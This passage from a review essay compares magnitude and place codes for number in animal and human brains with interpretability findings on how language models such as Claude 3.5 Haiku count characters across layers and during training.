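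Another possibility is that continuous quantities get a magnitude code and whole numbers a place code. When monkeys compare the frequencies of two vibrations, the firing rates of neurons in their frontal lobe rise or fall with the frequency they are remembering. When monkeys match numbers of dots or sounds, some prefrontal neurons respond most strongly to the same number in either form. But Nieder cites evidence that monkeys' prefrontal neurons can be tuned to the spacing of visual stripes, a continuous quantity. Those monkeys had learned to match the stripes, not to judge which had the higher frequency.

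Nieder therefore considers the task the most likely cause, since comparing suits a magnitude code and matching suits a place code. If so, monkeys trained to choose the larger of two numbers would develop neurons whose firing rises or falls with number, and monkeys trained to match vibrations would develop tuned neurons. At the time, nobody had tested both tasks on the same quantity. If the tuned neurons in monkeys that judged only color are real, a place code doesn't require a matching task.

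Tuned neurons may also make it easier to learn number symbols. The shape of the numeral 3 doesn't lie between those of 2 and 4 on any scale, so linking it to a neuron that already prefers three items is simpler than linking it to a level of activity. *Semantic Associations between Signs and Numerical Categories in the Prefrontal Cortex* examined monkeys that had learned to associate shapes with numbers of dots. Many of their prefrontal neurons preferred the same number whether it was shown as a shape or as dots.

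### Adaptation in people

After people look at many dots for a while, a smaller set of dots appears less numerous than it is. Aulet and Lourenco (2023), in *Visual adaptation reveals multichannel coding for numerosity*, used this adaptation effect to test how the brain encodes number without recording from neurons. If the brain compares one group of neurons that prefers small numbers with another that prefers large ones, adapting to a middle number should either reduce both groups' responses equally and have no effect on judgments, or shift all judgments in the same direction. If many groups each prefer a different number, numbers below the adapted one should look smaller and those above it should look larger.

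After adapting to 50 dots, participants underestimated groups of 10 to 50 dots and overestimated groups of 50 to 250, as expected from a place code. But the study had only eight participants, four for each range, and the tests of each effect treated pairs of numbers rather than people as independent observations. Total area and density also rose with number, so the participants may have adapted to those instead.

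Adaptation also affects responses that rise with number. Zhang, Hendrikx and colleagues (2025), in *Numerosity adaptation suppresses early visual responses*, scanned people as they watched displays of one to seven dots. Responses rose with number in early visual areas and were tuned to particular numbers in later areas, as the two-stage models predict. The early responses rose less steeply after people adapted to 20 dots than after they adapted to one, and this difference grew from earlier to later visual areas.

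These early responses may not represent number itself. They followed the dot pattern's total contrast energy slightly better than the number of dots, though the two are closely related. If adaptation only weakened these responses, every group should seem to contain fewer dots afterward. The overestimation of large groups that Aulet and Lourenco found would then need another cause, such as tuned neurons at a later stage.

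### Magnitude neurons during a matching task in pigeons

Wu, Peng and colleagues trained two pigeons to match numbers from 1 to 5 and recorded from the entopallium, a visual area that sends information to the high-level area where crows have tuned number neurons. Their recordings help separate the effects of task and processing stage. If a matching task were enough to produce a place code throughout the brain, the entopallium should have one too.

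Of 467 neurons, 191 responded to number regardless of which visual feature was controlled in that session. The researchers classified 155 of them as rising and 36 as falling. They sorted every number neuron by its overall trend, so a few may have had peaks inside the range. But straight lines on a logarithmic axis fit the individual response curves well, with an average R² of 0.88 for the rising group and 0.93 for the falling group. A neuron with a symmetric peak in the middle of the range would have an R² near zero.

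Some neurons separated 1 and 2 from 3, 4 and 5 but barely distinguished the numbers within each group, as a summation unit with a threshold between 2 and 3 would. The falling neurons began to encode number after 391 milliseconds on average, compared with 193 for the rising ones. In LIP, too, the falling neurons at first responded more strongly to larger numbers and reversed only after another 40 to 60 milliseconds. Such a delay would make sense if falling responses required inhibition from rising ones, although Wu, Peng and colleagues suggest feedback from higher areas.

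These results suggest that the stage of processing explains the magnitude code in the entopallium better than the task does. They don't show that the pigeons' brains later convert this code into a place code, because the researchers did not record from the later area in the same birds.

### The order the models predict

If the two-stage models are right, the brain builds the place code from a magnitude code. Neurons with rising or falling responses should then appear in earlier areas and respond sooner after the items come into view, and silencing them should weaken the tuned responses downstream. The recordings from pigeons and the human scans support the order of areas, but none of these studies silenced the magnitude neurons. The tuned units in the untrained network also show that a place code may not need a separate summation stage. Researchers can test the same prediction in a transformer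 by checking whether magnitude codes appear in earlier layers than place codes, and whether deleting the magnitude codes removes the later place codes.

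## Changes across layers and during training

In two-stage models of the brain, a magnitude code comes first and a place code develops from it. Language models could follow the same order from earlier to later layers or over the course of training. The evidence about layers is much better, because Gurnee and colleagues traced the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku back to the attention heads that compute it.

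### Straight outputs that add up to a curve

The count forms in the model's first two layers, layers 0 and 1. Attention heads affect it about four times as much as neurons do. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the outputs of the important heads in layer 0 at every count and plotted them in three dimensions. Each head's averages lay along a nearly straight line, but their sum across heads traced a curve. The heads in layer 1 each output a curve, and these add up to a more complex one.

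The researchers also estimated the count from these outputs by choosing the count whose probe matched them best. Five heads in layer 0 gave an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from both layers gave 0.97. For counts spread evenly from 1 to 150, these values correspond to typical errors of about 11.5 and 7.5 characters.

The code keeps getting sharper with each layer. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes after layers 0, 1, 2 and 3 and found that with each layer, the similarity between the directions for two counts fell off faster as the counts moved apart. The ripples at larger differences also grew, and the curve bent more.

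### How one head counts characters

An attention head's weights always add up to 1, so the head computes an average, but counting requires a sum. Gurnee and colleagues describe a simple head that gets around this by using the line break before the current line. The head puts all its attention on the line break when the line begins, then moves a fixed share of it to each new token. It outputs zero for the line break and, for any other token, a vector in a fixed direction whose length is proportional to the number of characters in that token.

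Suppose the share is one eighth. The last line of the aluminum prompt, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has eight tokens if the words, the number and the comma each count as one. Each space is part of the token that follows it.

| Token | Characters | Count so far | Attention left on the line break | Length of the output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| element | 7 | 7 | 7/8 | 0.875 |
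| with | 5 | 12 | 6/8 | 1.5 |
| atomic | 7 | 19 | 5/8 | 2.375 |
| number | 7 | 26 | 4/8 | 3.25 |
| 13 | 3 | 29 | 3/8 | 3.625 |
| , | 1 | 30 | 2/8 | 3.75 |
| also | 5 | 35 | 1/8 | 4.375 |
| called | 7 | 42 | 0 | 5.25 |

The output is one eighth of the count, so this head produces a linear magnitude code. It fails at the ninth token because no attention is left on the line break. A smaller share per token would cover longer lines, but the attention on the line break would still have to fall by the same amount at every token. If the line break kept a constant weight, eight times that of a token, each of j tokens would get a share of 1/(8 + j), and the output would level off at the average token length. The head that averages opening brackets in the sparse transformer has a similar weakness.

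The real heads make rougher estimates. One head in layer 0 attends only to the line break for about the first four tokens, then gradually shifts its attention to recent tokens. While it attends to the line break, it adds to the directions for character counts of 5 to 20 and suppresses those for 30 to 80. The line break stops getting attention at about eight tokens, so the head then adds to the direction for 40, at roughly five characters per token. It also corrects for token length, shifting the estimate toward 10 to 35 for short tokens and above 40 for long ones.

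For the same eight tokens, take 12 as the middle of the range from 5 to 20, and suppose the head moves a quarter of its attention at each token after the fourth. Before any correction, the estimate is 12 for the first four tokens and then 19, 26, 33 and 40. At "called", the estimate is close to the true count of 42. The head now attends to two short tokens ("13" and the comma) and two long ones, so the corrections roughly cancel. At "number", the estimate is still 12 when the true count is 26, because the line begins with long words that the head has not yet attended to. Other heads start shifting their attention earlier or later, so the sum of their outputs is more accurate than any one of them.

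A test with misleading text supports this account of the line break's role. Some counting heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt disrupted the model's prediction of a line break, even though the line's length stayed the same. Of the 180 two-character strings Gurnee and colleagues tried, most had only a moderate effect, and the disruptive ones were mostly code symbols. Strings that drew more attention from these heads tended to change the prediction more.

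### Why one head cannot bend the line

An attention head multiplies every input vector by the same matrix and takes a weighted average of the results. If those results all lie on a line, so does their average, whatever the attention weights are. More generally, a head can't add a dimension that its inputs lack.

The token lengths in Claude's embeddings don't lie on a line, since they form a circle in the first two components. The averaged outputs are probably nearly straight for another reason. If a head gives a share p of its attention to the text and the rest to the line break, its average output is roughly

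(1 − p)·b + p·t

where b is its output for the line break and t its average output for ordinary tokens. As the line gets longer, p rises from 0 to 1 and the output moves straight from b to t. Differences in token length largely cancel when we average over many lines.

The combined output of heads that make this move at different points in the line follows a path that changes direction. That alone would give a staircase magnitude code with gradual steps, because each head's output moves only one way. Peaks can appear if some heads subtract from a direction that others add to. Suppose one head's contribution to the direction for a count of 40 rises from 0 to 1 between the fourth and eighth tokens, and another's falls from 0 to -1 between the tenth and fourteenth. Activity along that direction then rises to 1 and falls back to 0, although each head's output still moves only one way. Dehaene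 and Changeux's network produces a preference for 4 by the same kind of subtraction.

About a third of the way through the model, the boundary heads also build their curve for the number of characters remaining from outputs that are each almost one-dimensional.

### Whether a magnitude code turns into a place code

The first step in Claude resembles a change from magnitude to place, but it happens within a single layer. The heads in layer 0 add their outputs to the residual stream together, so the stream already contains a coarse curve when layer 1 receives it. Gurnee and colleagues also found position features after layer 0, and they did not find an earlier layer where the residual stream encodes the count only as a magnitude.

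Token lengths are also encoded on a curve, a circle, before the attention heads act, and layer 0 has overlapping features for short, medium and long words. Near the output, where the model compares the characters remaining with the length of the next word, the curves are only moderately bent. So the model as a whole doesn't progress steadily from straight to curved codes, though these codes represent different quantities with different ranges.

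The Claude study shows that the heads' nearly straight outputs add up to a curved code, and that the code sharpens over the first few layers. That the peaks come from subtraction between heads is still a conjecture, which researchers could test by deleting the heads one at a time. If a feature stops responding above 50 characters because one head cancels another, deleting the canceling head should leave the feature active at higher counts, changing its response from a hump to a step.

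Other quantities change differently with depth. The single component that Bassi and Tomar found for bracket depth and table column dominates at middle to late layers. Singh found that the order of digits, months and sizes was about equally clear at every depth of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and attributes this to the model having finished learning. But a trained model can still build a code layer by layer, as Claude does with the character count. A simpler explanation is that Singh entered each word or digit on its own, so the embedding could already contain that item's place in the order and later layers had nothing to count.

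The layer where a code is clearest is not always the one where the model uses it. Cacioli's interventions on number size, for example, had less effect in the late layers, where logarithmic spacing was most visible.

### The best layers in open models

Sinii and Balagansky trained a linear probe for the character count at every layer of seven open models.

| Model | Layer with the best probe | R² |
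| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 160M | 3 | 0.744 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.852 |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 |
| Pythia 410M | 6 | 0.724 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.868 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.491 |

The median best layer is layer 6, and no model's best layer is among its first two. In Claude, a linear probe reaches 0.985 after layer 1. The open models may need more layers to add up token lengths. But because every line in the replication had the same width, the probes could also be reading the number of characters remaining. Claude computes that quantity later than the count, and if the Gemma models do the same, that could explain why their best layers come late.

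These results show where a linear probe works best, which is not necessarily where the tuning curves are sharpest. The researchers examined the curve's shape and the tuned features only at each model's best layer. Repeating those measurements at every layer would show whether the bumps narrow with depth, as they do in Claude's first four layers.

### A line that appears late and fades

No published study seems to have tracked how a language model's representation of a single quantity changes during training, either in its tuning curves or in its number of dimensions. The available evidence comes from a small comparison model, periodic codes, and studies that measure something broader.

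Singh's comparison transformers come closest to showing a code as it forms. At all three model sizes, the line appeared well after the model had learned its training pairs. The line then faded, and accuracy on distant pairs fell with it, although weight decay stayed the same.

The proof that a norm penalty favors a line doesn't explain this history because, as Singh notes, it describes the best arrangement and not the path training takes. The proof also uses a simplified network, and the decline suggests that the line isn't a stable end point for the real one.

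The fading line probably isn't turning into a place code, because that change wouldn't require accuracy on distant pairs to fall. A linear readout can compare distant items just as well when each has its own direction. The model may instead be losing the overall order while retaining the answers to its training pairs. Plotting the distances between embeddings after the peak would help distinguish these possibilities.

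### Periodic codes that grow smoothly

In language models, at least one kind of number code, a periodic one, develops gradually. Fu and colleagues followed a transformer with about 300 million parameters through training on roughly 9.4 billion tokens of web text. For periods of 2, 5 and 10, the power of the corresponding waves and the accuracy of linear probes rose smoothly from the start. The researchers suggest that varied text favors gradual learning because numbers keep appearing in new contexts, so the model can't just memorize a fixed set of examples.

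Probe accuracy is the more informative of the two measures, since the frequencies of numbers alone can produce the waves. But both measures combine a thousand number embeddings, so sudden changes for individual numbers could disappear in the average. The smooth growth also does not show how the model encodes number size, which could be by place, by magnitude or both while its periodic code develops.

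Models don't always learn numbers gradually. When Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on sums with one token per number, one run abruptly began to solve new sums. The training data may therefore affect both which code a model learns and how suddenly that code appears.

### When models begin to compare true values

A model's behavior can show when it starts to use a quantity. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested four sizes of the open model OLMo-2 on questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger, using checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The models first tended to choose the country that their training text mentions more often, then whichever country came first or last in the question. The models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters never went on to choose by actual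 area. The 13-billion-parameter model did so after about 1 trillion training tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion.

Chan and colleagues measured answers rather than activations, so these stages don't show which code the network uses. They do show how looking for a code in early checkpoints could mislead. Larger countries tend to appear more often in text, with a correlation of 0.62 between the logarithms of area and frequency, so a linear probe could seem to find a magnitude code for area when it has found how familiar each country is. Comparing France with Brazil would distinguish the two, because France appears about three times as often but is much smaller.

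The training text partly controls these stages. When Chan and colleagues trained models with 163 million parameters on text that mentioned countries about equally often, the early preference for common countries weakened and correct comparisons appeared sooner. But selecting texts to even out the frequencies also changed their topics, which could account for some of the effect.

### Why slow waves might come first

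There is a theoretical reason to expect a magnitude-like stage early in training. *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* (2025) examines models that learn to reproduce a matrix as a product of smaller ones. Starting from small weights, such a model learns the components with the largest eigenvalues first. In the simplest case, the learned strength w of a component with eigenvalue λ follows

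dw/dt = 2w(λ − w)

While w is small, it grows exponentially at a rate of 2λ, so large components get ahead.

Word embeddings solve a similar problem when their dot products learn to match a table of co-occurrences. Take 100 values on an open range, such as years, with the exponential kernel from Karkada and colleagues' theory. If σ is half the range and every component starts at a strength of 0.001, they reach half their final strength at these times:

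| Shape of the component | Eigenvalue | Time to half strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly constant | 57.5 | 0.10 |
| Rises through most of the range | 19.5 | 0.25 |
| Peaks in the middle | 7.9 | 0.57 |
| Turns back twice | 4.0 | 1.04 |

For a while, the values differ mainly along the rising component, which is close to a magnitude code. The later components then bend the curve and make the code more local.

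But even in this simple model, the magnitude stage is clear only when the final place code is broad, and it gets shorter as that code gets narrower. If σ is a tenth as large, the rising component reaches half strength at 0.49 and the one with a central peak at 0.54, so the stage almost disappears.

It is unknown whether transformers behave this way. They are nonlinear, and their optimizers change how fast components grow relative to one another. Muon, which Fu and colleagues used, evens out the size of each update across directions, which could remove much of large components' head start.

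### Measuring the code at successive checkpoints

Existing checkpoint studies have data that could show whether a network develops a place or magnitude code, but they measure other things. In *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts*, Wang and Varma (2025) saved an image classifier after each of 90 epochs, or passes through its training data, and showed the saved versions pictures of one to nine items. As training progressed, the similarity between the network's representations of two numbers depended more clearly on how far apart the numbers were. They also reconstructed a number line, which became more orderly. But they set their scaling method to return a one-dimensional solution, so it would have produced a line from a place code too. The same activation vectors could be used to plot tuning curves and count components.

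*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) measured the overall dimensionality of activations in OLMo and Pythia checkpoints. This dimensionality changed in three phases, with a similar pattern at different depths. The measurement doesn't show how the few dimensions used for one quantity changed, because that quantity's representation could straighten while the whole representation expands.

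*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) looked for the components that perform particular tasks, including a greater-than comparison, in Pythia models at 154 checkpoints. The checkpoints run from the untrained model to step 143,000 and are closely spaced at the start. Identifying these components doesn't show whether they encode a quantity by place or by magnitude, because the same heads could use either code.

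Pythia 410M would suit the missing experiment, because it has these checkpoints and learns to break lines fairly well. Researchers could give every checkpoint the same prose at many line widths, then measure the tuning curves of single neurons and the distances between the average vectors for each count. If a magnitude code comes first, the distances should satisfy the inequality for rising and falling units when the count first becomes readable, and violate it only later. Neurons that peak inside the range should also appear after those that only rise or only fall. If neurons with peaks appear as soon as the count is readable, the model can learn a place code without going through a magnitude stage.
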